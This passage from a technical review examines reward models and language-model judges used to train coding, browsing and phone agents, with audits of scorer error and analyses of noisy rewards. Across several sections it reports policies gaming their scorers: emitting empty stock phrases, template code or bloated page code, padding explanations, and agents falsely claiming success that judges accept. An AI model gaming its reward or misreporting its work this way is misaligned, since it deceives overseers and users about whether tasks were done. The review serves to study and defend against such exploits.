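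The classifier that supported steady learning had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other classifier's and about a third of its calibration error. The two were also trained on different mixtures of data, so the comparison does not show which of these differences led to steady learning.

GRPO also makes these measures less predictive of how well a reward will work in training. It compares each rollout only with others in its group, so scores that are all 0.2 too high produce the same advantages as correct ones. Only miscalibration that differs between rollouts of the same task does harm. Shum and colleagues computed the AUC over 16,000 rollouts, 32 for each of 500 tasks, so most of the pairs it covers come from different tasks. A classifier can order many of these pairs correctly just by recognising the easier task. GRPO never compares rollouts from different tasks, so an AUC computed within each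 task would better measure the reward's usefulness.

The final SWE-RM model had an AUC of 0.768 and a calibration error of 0.047 on rollouts from Qwen3-Coder-Max. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised that agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%. It still ranked the failing attempt above the passing one in nearly a quarter of pairs, according to the benchmark's tests, which have many faults themselves. As a training reward, it worked best when combined with test results.

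### How much data, which labels and how much context

Adding training data mattered most when there was little of it. With fewer than 5,000 training rollouts, the chosen patches could get worse as the number of candidates grew. More candidates bring more unfamiliar rollouts, and a single failure with a mistakenly high score can be chosen over a success. With more than 20,000 training rollouts, extra candidates generally helped. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 barely improved selection but separated successes from failures more clearly. Calibration also improved with more data. The model trained on 500 rollouts had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of the model trained on 100,000.

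Shum and colleagues then kept the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of successes to failures. These are the results on rollouts from Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solves 51.6% of the tasks in a single attempt:

| Successes : failures | AUC | Calibration error | Success after choosing from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% |
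| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

The ratio had a large effect on calibration and a small effect on ranking. Base rates probably explain part of this, since a classifier trained on eight failures for every success gives low scores to an agent that succeeds half the time. They cannot explain all of it, because the balanced data matched Flash's success rate most closely but gave a larger error than the 2:1 data. A policy's success rate also changes during training, so a classifier that starts out well calibrated may not stay that way.

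The source of the rollouts mattered as well. Mixing the agent's own rollouts with Claude's gave a higher AUC than using either alone.

Context length is the amount of text the classifier can read at once. Earlier classifiers for coding agents were mostly limited to 32,000 tokens, enough to score only 12.5% of the rollouts in this experiment. That share rose to 99.5% at 128,000 tokens and 100% at 256,000. The success rate after selection was 66.8% with 16,000 tokens, no better than a single attempt, and rose to 74.4% with 256,000. In training, a short context would hurt most on hard tasks, whose rollouts tend to be longest.

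### Judging a browsing agent on live websites

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained a browsing agent on real websites. They used a judge because they had no access to the sites' databases and the pages kept changing. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, works from screenshots and ends each task by calling a tool named "done" with its final answer.

A program screens each rollout before the judge sees it. Every response must close its reasoning with the required tag and contain a tool call that the program can read. A rollout that runs out of steps, hits a browser error or never gives a final answer gets no reward, and the program does not call the judge. With $F$ as the result of the format check and $J_{\text{judge}}$ as the judge's verdict, the reward is

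$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if repeated format errors ended the rollout} \\ 0 & \text{if } F(\tau) = 0 \\ J_{\text{judge}}(\tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the remaining rollouts, the judge receives the instruction, the final answer, the last three screenshots and a history of the agent's actions. After each action, a program compares the page before and after and adds a line of feedback to the history. For example, if the agent types one city into a search box and the site replaces it with another, the program records the mismatch. The judge can therefore detect errors that the last three screenshots no longer show.

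The judge answers SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS. The program that reads its answer looks for "NOT SUCCESS" first, because a search for "SUCCESS" alone would count every rejection as an approval. If the judge times out, the program removes the rollout from the update so that a network fault does not count as the agent's failure.

Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. A typical training run needed 43,200 calls to it, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents per verdict. To avoid this cost, they collected 12,500 rollouts with GPT-4.1's verdicts and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to reproduce its reasons and verdicts. On 500 other rollouts, this judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time.

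The small judge also worked as a training reward. The agent's average success over three benchmarks was 68.3% after training with the distilled judge and 68.4% with GPT-4.1. The averages hide larger differences in both directions, however:

| Benchmark | Trained with GPT-4.1 | Trained with the distilled judge |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.1% | 68.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| DeepShop | 64.0% | 68.7% |

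Language models also judge success on these benchmarks, and the distilled judge may share their errors as well as those of GPT-4.1, from which it learned. On AgentRewardBench, a separate collection of 1,302 web rollouts, its precision was 72.8%, so more than a quarter of the rollouts it approved counted as failures. Yang and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on the judge's quality because those rollouts lack the feedback lines normally included in its input.

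In another run, the researchers used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without training it for the job. The agent earned higher rewards than it did under GPT-4.1 or the distilled judge, but it completed substantially fewer tasks in evaluation, as judged by GPT-4.1. The distilled judge also has 8 billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference between the two small judges. The reward curve alone would have made the untrained judge look like the best of the three.

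### Getting a finer score from a judge

Success-or-failure verdicts produce many ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of identical rewards. Grading from 1 to 20 only partly solves this, because judges still give many different rollouts the same grade. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a tie rate of 27% for an ordinary judge on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

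Their remedy resembles SWE-RM's use of token probabilities but needs no training. The judge reads two rollouts and grades each, and the program averages over all the grades it might have given, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar{g}(\tau) = \sum_{g=1}^{20} g \cdot P(\text{grade} = g \mid \tau)$$

A judge's score for a rollout can be the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Suppose the judge gives one patch a grade of 14 with probability 0.6 and 15 with probability 0.4, and gives another patch 14 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1. The most likely grade is 14 for both patches, but the averages are 14.4 and 14.1. The judge may also grade each rollout on several criteria and read it several times, and the final score is then the mean of these averages.

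Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge pairs of successful and failed rollouts. It scored the successful rollout higher in 73.1% of pairs when they used only its most likely grade, and in 77.5% when they used the 20 most likely grades. In a separate test, combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with about 76% for the best single criterion. These gains are modest, and the judge still scored the failed rollout higher in more than a fifth of pairs. A finer score breaks ties, but GRPO magnifies small score differences within a group, including those that wrongly favor a failed rollout.

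### Overoptimisation

The pattern in OpenWebRL, where reward rose while success fell, is older than language-model agents. OpenAI's work on summaries showed it in 2020, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) described it with a formula.

Measuring human preference for hundreds of policies would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparison labels, then optimised policies against each proxy while recording the gold score.

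They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. A larger $\alpha$ means that optimisation brings more real improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means that the proxy's errors consume it sooner. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

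$$\frac{dR_{\text{gold}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{gold}}(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.79 when $d^* = 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20. Beyond the peak the gain falls, although the proxy's score does not, and it returns to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, at $e$ times the peak distance. Since $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence at that point is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak, or about 148.

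Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons both raised the peak gold reward. A KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point but didn't raise the peak. At any given distance, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early.

In later work, Shum and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both trained their agents without a KL penalty, which leaves the quality of the scorer and the decision when to stop as the main protections against this failure. The formula describes a smooth decline in tests where each episode was a single response, but judges can fail much more suddenly. A policy may discover one kind of output that the judge wrongly accepts and soon produce little else. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the outcome depends less on how often a scorer errs than on whether the policy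 can find and reproduce the error. A false positive of this kind is called an exploitable error.

A second "gold" model is a safer measure of success than the training reward, but it can also fail. In one experiment the survey describes, policies trained against judges that reason before answering learned to write text that fooled the gold judge as well.

### Judges that accept empty answers

The most obvious exploitable error is accepting an answer with no content. In one of the mathematics studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers gave judges a single punctuation mark or a stock opening such as "Thought process:" instead of a solution. Llama-3-70B accepted these on average 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. When the researchers trained a policy against a susceptible judge, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training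 runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps.

These judges compare an answer with a reference solution, so an answer that is just a colon should be easy to reject. Some newer models do reject it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried 14 such patterns on Qwen3.8-27B, and it accepted each one on at most 1.5% of problems. For an older judge, a program could screen out empty answers before they reach the judge, as OpenWebRL's format check skips rollouts without a final answer.

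Another defence, judge hardening, fine-tunes the judge on outputs it wrongly accepted, with the correct verdict attached. In one set of ten training runs in the survey, hardening cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42. Across two datasets, it prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so someone has to keep finding such strings and retraining the judge on them.

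### Code-like messages and longer source code

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in a simulated smartphone where agents handle email, calendars and shopping. The scorer compares each action that changes the phone's state with a reference list. A program checks exact values, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model compares free text, such as the wording of a reply.

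With this scorer as the training reward, the policy learned to exploit a weakness in search tasks. A typical search task asks in which city most of the user's friends live. The agent can look up any information, but its only scored action is the message with the answer, so the reward depends almost entirely on how the judge interprets that message. The policy learned to fill it with template code whose nested conditions never stated an answer. The judge accepted this code, which grew more complex during training.

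Froger and colleagues added a second question for the judge, about the message's style rather than the task. This stopped the exploit in their later experiments. The style question works because no user wants an answer in template code, whatever they asked. It would not stop a fluent message that names the wrong city.

In the same work, a scorer had much higher precision when a program handled every check that could be made exact. On 450 rollouts with human labels, a judge that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half the rollouts it approved were failures. The combined scorer, which used the same language model, reached 0.99. The agents that produced these rollouts had not been trained against the scorer, so this figure does not account for exploits a policy might find during optimisation.

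A judge of web design has even less to compare with, because a request for a page has no single correct result. *The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen team's first judge for such tasks, which reads a page's source code and screenshots and scores them against a checklist of about 26 items per task, covering areas such as function, layout and content. On 671 tasks, it ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But when comparing two individual pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of tasks hides such errors in the model rankings, but GRPO compares attempts within one group at a single task, without that averaging.

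During training, the policy raised its score by writing longer and longer style sheets and scripts. A screenshot does not show whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad address, so the judge had to infer this from the code, and it apparently treated longer code as evidence of more functionality.

The team built a judge that operates the page. A language model first reads the checklist and the page's structure and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program then carries out the list in a real browser and records the screen, the changes to the page and any error messages. A judge scores the recording and the code against the checklist. *The Verification Horizon* rejects using a fully autonomous agent, which could adapt its actions to what it saw, because it costs more and its mistakes accumulate from step to step. However, a fixed list can't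 adapt, so if the second click opens an unexpected window, the remaining actions may test nothing.

Policies trained with the interactive judge scored higher on held-out tasks than those trained with either of two static judges, and their code did not keep growing. The team also used the judge to filter training data. They generated four pages per task, kept the one the judge rated best and fine-tuned a model on the results, which raised its score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. The interactive judge still receives the source code, so the improvement comes from the added evidence about behaviour, not from hiding the code.

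### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

A developer who tests a judge with known tricks may find a dozen that work, and would like to know which of them matters. Lyu and colleagues addressed this question in November 2026. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge then rewards it. They therefore defined the exposure of a pattern $f$ as the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

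$$\text{exposure}_f = N \times \hat{p}_f \times \text{FPR}_f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}_f$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and $\text{FPR}_f$ is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is accepted 63% of the time has an exposure of 6.5. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of responses but is accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. The policy should therefore find the first pattern sooner.

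The experiments used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics problems with whole-number answers and seven judges. The policy produced the 14 patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and 300 training steps without intervention brought no change. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce each pattern at a chosen rate before reinforcement learning.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs, and the pattern that the policy produced most often in two. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, chosen so that predictions based on exposure differed from those based on either acceptance or production frequency. The policy first exploited the pattern with the higher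 exposure in all six. In four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the next pattern exploited in three of them.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit that judge. One judge was correct on 97.9% of a standard test and another on 93.3%, yet on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge happened to accept the planted patterns more often.

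Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick that the judge accepted was often one of the few rewarded responses in its group. GRPO gave such a trick about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy problem. Blocking the most likely trick delayed exploitation but did not end it, because the policy switched to another. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

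The audit takes few resources compared with training, since 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of those in one run, were enough to estimate the rates. A developer could do the same for a browsing agent by sampling rollouts from the starting policy, grouping the ways they fail and giving the judge examples of each. But the developer must already know the patterns, and the starting policy must already produce them. Gaia2's template code became more elaborate during training, so an audit of the starting policy might well have missed it.

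## Measuring how often a scorer is wrong and what its errors do to learning

Testing a judge with known tricks reveals some of its weak points, but not how often it misjudges ordinary attempts. To measure that, a developer needs rollouts whose true outcomes people have independently established. The rollouts should come from the policy that will be trained on the judge's scores, because another model may fail in different ways.

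### Auditing a scorer against expert labels

The developer samples rollouts from the policy, asks people who know the tasks to label each one a success or a failure, and runs the scorer on the same rollouts. Comparing labels with verdicts gives the numbers of false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), along with those of true positives (TP), the successes that the scorer accepts, and true negatives (TN), the failures it rejects. Four measures follow:

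$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad f_+ = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad f_- = \frac{FN}{TP+FN}$$

A scorer's signal strength is $J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$, where $f_+$ is its false-positive rate and $f_-$ is its false-negative rate (one minus the recall). $J$ is 1 for a perfect scorer, 0 for one that guesses at random and −1 for one that is always wrong.

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) did such an audit for browsing agents in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*. They collected 1,302 rollouts on five benchmarks, using agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Six experts labelled the rollouts from the screenshots, actions and agents' written reasoning. Lù and colleagues then compared these labels with the verdicts of each benchmark's own rules and of several judges. The best judge was GPT-4o, given the agent's actions, its reasoning and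 a text version of the final page.

They set aside 196 rollouts for development. The published percentages for the other 1,106 correspond to 295 successes, a rate of 26.7%, and to these counts:

| | Benchmark rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 165 | 245 |
| Successes rejected | 130 | 50 |
| Failures accepted | 32 | 106 |
| Failures rejected | 779 | 705 |
| Precision | 83.8% | 69.8% |
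| Recall | 55.9% | 83.1% |
| False-positive rate | 3.9% | 13.1% |
| $J$ | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The rules rejected nearly half of the successful rollouts. In one, an exact-match rule rejected a full-sentence answer that correctly named Acadia National Park. The judge mostly erred by passing failed rollouts. It passed an agent that was told to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart. It also tended to accept the agent's own account. When one agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and reported success, the judge repeated the claim.

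Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse. The judge accepted only 13% of failures, but about 30% of the rollouts it accepted were failures, because failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one. Precision therefore depends on the policy's success rate. If the error rates stayed the same but the policy succeeded on only 5% of its attempts, the judge's precision would drop to 25% and the rules' to 43%.

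Results also differed between benchmarks, which the totals don't show. On WorkArena, the rules did slightly better than the judge, with a $J$ of 0.92 compared with 0.87. The judge was little use for finding unrequested changes because only 7.7% of its flags were right, although it flagged 91.7% of the rollouts in which experts saw possible side effects.

The labels contain errors too. When a second expert relabelled one agent's WebArena rollouts, the two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time. Small samples also make the estimate of the judge's $J$ imprecise. With 100 rollouts and the same success rate, only about 27 would be successes, and the 95% margin of error on $J$ would be about ±0.16.

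These agents and judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may make fewer errors or different ones. In the 2026 audit by Gan and colleagues, WebArena's rules missed at most a quarter of GPT-5.5's verified successes, compared with 46% of successes on WebArena in the older audit. The two audits used different tasks and agents, so the lower rate may not mean that the rules improved.

### A matching success rate can hide errors

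*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a better judge, WebJudge. A model first lists the requirements in the instruction, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then rates every screenshot for relevance and keeps the important ones. Finally, it uses the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the action history to decide whether the agent succeeded. Judges that saw only the final screenshot, or all of them at once, agreed with people less often as rollouts grew longer. WebJudge's agreement with people stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

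On three of the five benchmarks, the agents' success rates as estimated by WebJudge with GPT-4o differed from the experts' figures by an average of 5.9 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the official rules. But a scorer can match the overall success rate and still be wrong about individual rollouts if its false positives and false negatives cancel out. For example, a scorer that accepted a random 26.7% of rollouts would match the overall rate in the audit but have a $J$ of zero.

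For WebArena, the published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts behind them, 119 successes and 191 failures, and so to compute $J$ for each scorer:

| Scorer on WebArena | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules | 79.0% | 53.8% | 8.9% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o judge of Lù and colleagues | 70.2% | 89.1% | 23.6% | 0.66 |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 72.6% | 82.4% | 19.4% | 0.63 |
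| WebJudge-7B | 77.5% | 72.3% | 13.1% | 0.59 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 81.2% | 58.0% | 8.4% | 0.50 |

WebJudge-7B uses a small trained model to choose the screenshots, which cuts the number of calls to a large model to two per rollout. Among the four judges, those with higher precision have lower $J$, because the stricter judges lose more $J$ by rejecting successes than they gain by avoiding false positives. A developer would choose the judge in the last row based on precision, but the one in the second row based on $J$. Which measure is better depends on how the errors affect training.

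### Why random errors shrink the signal by *J*

Let $r^*$ be the true outcome of a rollout, 1 or 0, and let $r$ be the scorer's verdict. Suppose that the errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends on whether the rollout succeeded and on nothing else about it. A failure then earns $f_+$ on average and a success earns $1 - f_-$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f_+ + (1 - f_+ - f_-)\,r^* = f_+ + J r^*$$

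If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is $f_+ + Jp$. Subtracting this average gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] - \mathbb{E}[r] = J\,(r^* - p)$$

With a perfect scorer, the right-hand side would be $r^* - p$, so random errors multiply the mean-centred signal by $J$. The update for each rollout is its advantage times the direction that makes the rollout more likely. Random errors are unrelated to that direction, so they shrink the expected update to $J$ times its size without changing its direction.

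A quarter of attempts repair the date bug, so with perfect tests the centred reward is +0.75 for a repair and −0.25 for a failure. A scorer with the GPT-4o judge's overall $J$ of 0.70 would shrink these to +0.53 and −0.18 on average, and one with the rules' $J$ of 0.52 would shrink them to +0.39 and −0.13. The false-positive rate affects the centred reward only through $J$, because it otherwise adds the same amount to every rollout's expected reward, which centring subtracts.

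GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change. With $q = f_+ + Jp$ as the share of rollouts that the scorer accepts, a very large group has a signal of

$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

relative to a perfect scorer. This is the correlation between the verdict and the true outcome. In a small group the standard deviation itself varies by chance, so the factor is different. These are the values for the two scorers in the audit, assuming that their errors are random:

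| True success rate | Scorer | Mean-centred only ($J$) | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7% | Rules | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 26.7% | GPT-4o judge | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 5% | Rules | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 5% | GPT-4o judge | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

In groups of eight, the judge still does better than the rules, though on hard tasks its advantage is smaller than $J$ suggests. In very large groups on hard tasks, the rules do better, because almost every rollout fails and even a modest false-positive rate produces many more wrong rewards than right ones.

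### Slower learning or a worse result

If random errors only shrink the update, more training should make up for them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out this argument for GRPO. In their simplest model, the policy gives either a correct or an incorrect answer, and the share of incorrect answers, $b$, changes over time as

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

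where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Above zero, incorrect answers die out eventually, however noisy the scorer. At zero nothing changes on average, and below zero the policy unlearns the task.

Rad and colleagues tested this on short Python problems, each answered in one response. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for 1,410 steps with groups of eight, flipping the test results at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

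| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results change direction at zero, as predicted. The two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ because false positives do more harm than false negatives. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of this difference. At the starting success rate, the same calculation for groups of eight gives 33% of the clean signal with only false negatives and 27% with only false positives.

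The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment does not show that they would have caught up. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), by contrast, proves that corrupted rewards lead to a strictly worse policy. Gupta and Joshi trace much of the disagreement to the training set-up. The noise-correction experiments used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, and random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Rad and colleagues also predict a lasting drop in performance under a KL penalty. Training then settles where the penalty balances the push from the reward. Noise weakens that push, so the model ends up closer to where it started.

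The most striking example of tolerance to wrong rewards comes from mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that $J$ averaged only 0.2 across questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Yet Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, even though average $J$ was higher, at 0.4. The formula does not explain this collapse.

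Results from Qwen models on MATH-500 also need caution. The related Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on it from random rewards, although these have $J = 0$, which predicts no gain. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test problems before, since it could complete 54.6% of them word for word when given the first 60% of the text. Or the clipping rule in the training algorithm may strengthen habits that already suit mathematics. Either way, a benchmark score can rise even when the scorer gives no information about which answers are correct.

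### Errors that depend on what the policy does

The derivation of $J$ assumes that a scorer's chance of error depends only on whether the rollout succeeded. Real scorers break this assumption because they make systematic errors. A rule that requires an exact string always rejects correct answers written as full sentences, and a judge that relies on the agent's account can be wrong whenever the agent claims a success it did not achieve. If such errors depend on something the policy controls, training changes how often they happen.

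Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors on sums of three to six decimal numbers. A program knew every answer, and the researchers added one chosen error at a time to its verdicts. They trained two models for 500 steps and measured the share of new sums that each solved in a single attempt:

| Error added to the scorer | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
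|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The formatting error did little harm because the policy could drop the mark and keep learning. In a more extreme test, the scorer rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to evade the language detector with repetitive English words. Accuracy recovered slowly in both cases, but the scorer's error had changed how the models wrote. A browsing agent trained on exact-match rules could similarly learn to give bare answers when a user would prefer a sentence.

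When the scorer accepted "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and continued with mostly correct arithmetic. Soon every response earned a reward of 1, so the policy had nothing more to learn from. When the scorer accepted "python" instead, the policy learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output. The scorer rewarded these responses whether or not the answer was correct, while honest working sometimes earned nothing and became less likely.

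Some systematic errors, such as a faulty reference answer, come with the question and are outside the policy's control. Gupta and Joshi report that training on a model's own wrong answers as reference labels lowered mathematics accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. In another study they cover, incomplete tests for short programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. The wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps. Defective test suites for coding agents might do equally little harm if each flaw affects only one task, but that result does not cover flaws that recur across tasks.

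### Which false positives a policy exploits

To find out why "Certainly" and "python" led to such different outcomes, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. They measured how often the untrained model wrote each phrase and how well the responses containing it did under the true scorer. For a phrase $t$, their measure is the conditional advantage

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

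where $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the phrase and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect scorer would give response $y$. A positive value means that the phrase tends to accompany correct answers. Four examples show how the two measures combine:

| Accepted phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
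| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The common phrase that accompanied wrong answers ruined the policy, which ended up repeating its prompt. The rarer phrase with a similar conditional advantage did almost no damage, because correct answers without it earned rewards more often and replaced it. The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working until nearly every response earned a reward and learning stalled.

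Measuring $J$ at the start would not have revealed the problem. The scorer that accepted "reason step by" initially rewarded at most about 15% of wrong answers, for a $J$ of roughly 0.85. A scorer that accepted half of the wrong answers at random had a $J$ of only 0.5, yet OLMo reached 87.4% with it. Egashira and colleagues found another case in which a scorer with fewer errors produced worse policies. They narrowed a tolerance band so that the scorer accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value instead of both. The policies did worse, apparently because training pushed them to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

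A policy can exploit a scorer's error only if it can find it. When the "python" test was repeated with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word during training and learned almost as if the scorer had been perfect. Exploitation also depended on how reliably the scorer accepted "python". When it did so only half the time, the base models did not exploit the error. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

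### Why error rates shift after the audit

The rates in an audit describe one policy at one time. In the "reason step by" run, the false-positive rate started near 15%, which would have looked tolerable. Under the tolerance-band scorer, it rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, although nobody had changed the scorer.

A scorer's error rates can also change when the policy isn't exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, which were presumably more convincing. The same judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. As a policy improves, its remaining failures become harder to spot, and the judge scores the tasks it still has to learn least accurately.

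For these reasons, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. An audit should also record what the accepted failures have in common. If the agent falsely reported success in thirty of them, training could reinforce that habit, whereas thirty unrelated oversights may act like random noise. Gaia2's search scorer, a judge used to train agents, had a recurring error of this kind, in which it accepted template code as an answer.

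### Seven faulty scorers and an exact oracle

In most experiments, the more trusted score is itself a judge or a limited set of tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task where a program can compute the true score of every response. A policy decides whether to allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. The model must explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the program can list every minimal set of features whose values determine the decision. The true score rewards citing the features in these sets and no others.

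The researchers built seven faulty versions of this scorer. Before training, they measured each one's selection error, the probability that it rates the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. For a success-or-failure scorer, this equals $(1-J)/2$, so a selection error of 0.5 means $J$ is zero. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each scorer for 150 steps. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. The table shows both results where they ran the training twice.

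| Scorer | Fault | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks "allow" or "block" and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Rewards features that fix the decision, however many extra ones appear | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Rewards finding the right features and ignores wrong ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
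| Random noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Treats some related features as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.023 or 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a model to read which features the response cites | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Under the sufficiency scorer, the model learned to pad its explanations, because citing nearly every feature always determines the decision. By the end it cited about eight features, compared with about four under the exact scorer. On held-out tasks, the first sufficiency run scored 0.940 by the sufficiency measure and 0.667 by the true one. Under the outcome-only scorer, almost every response contained the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The coarse and outdated scorers often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked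 responses correctly, which is what GRPO depends on.

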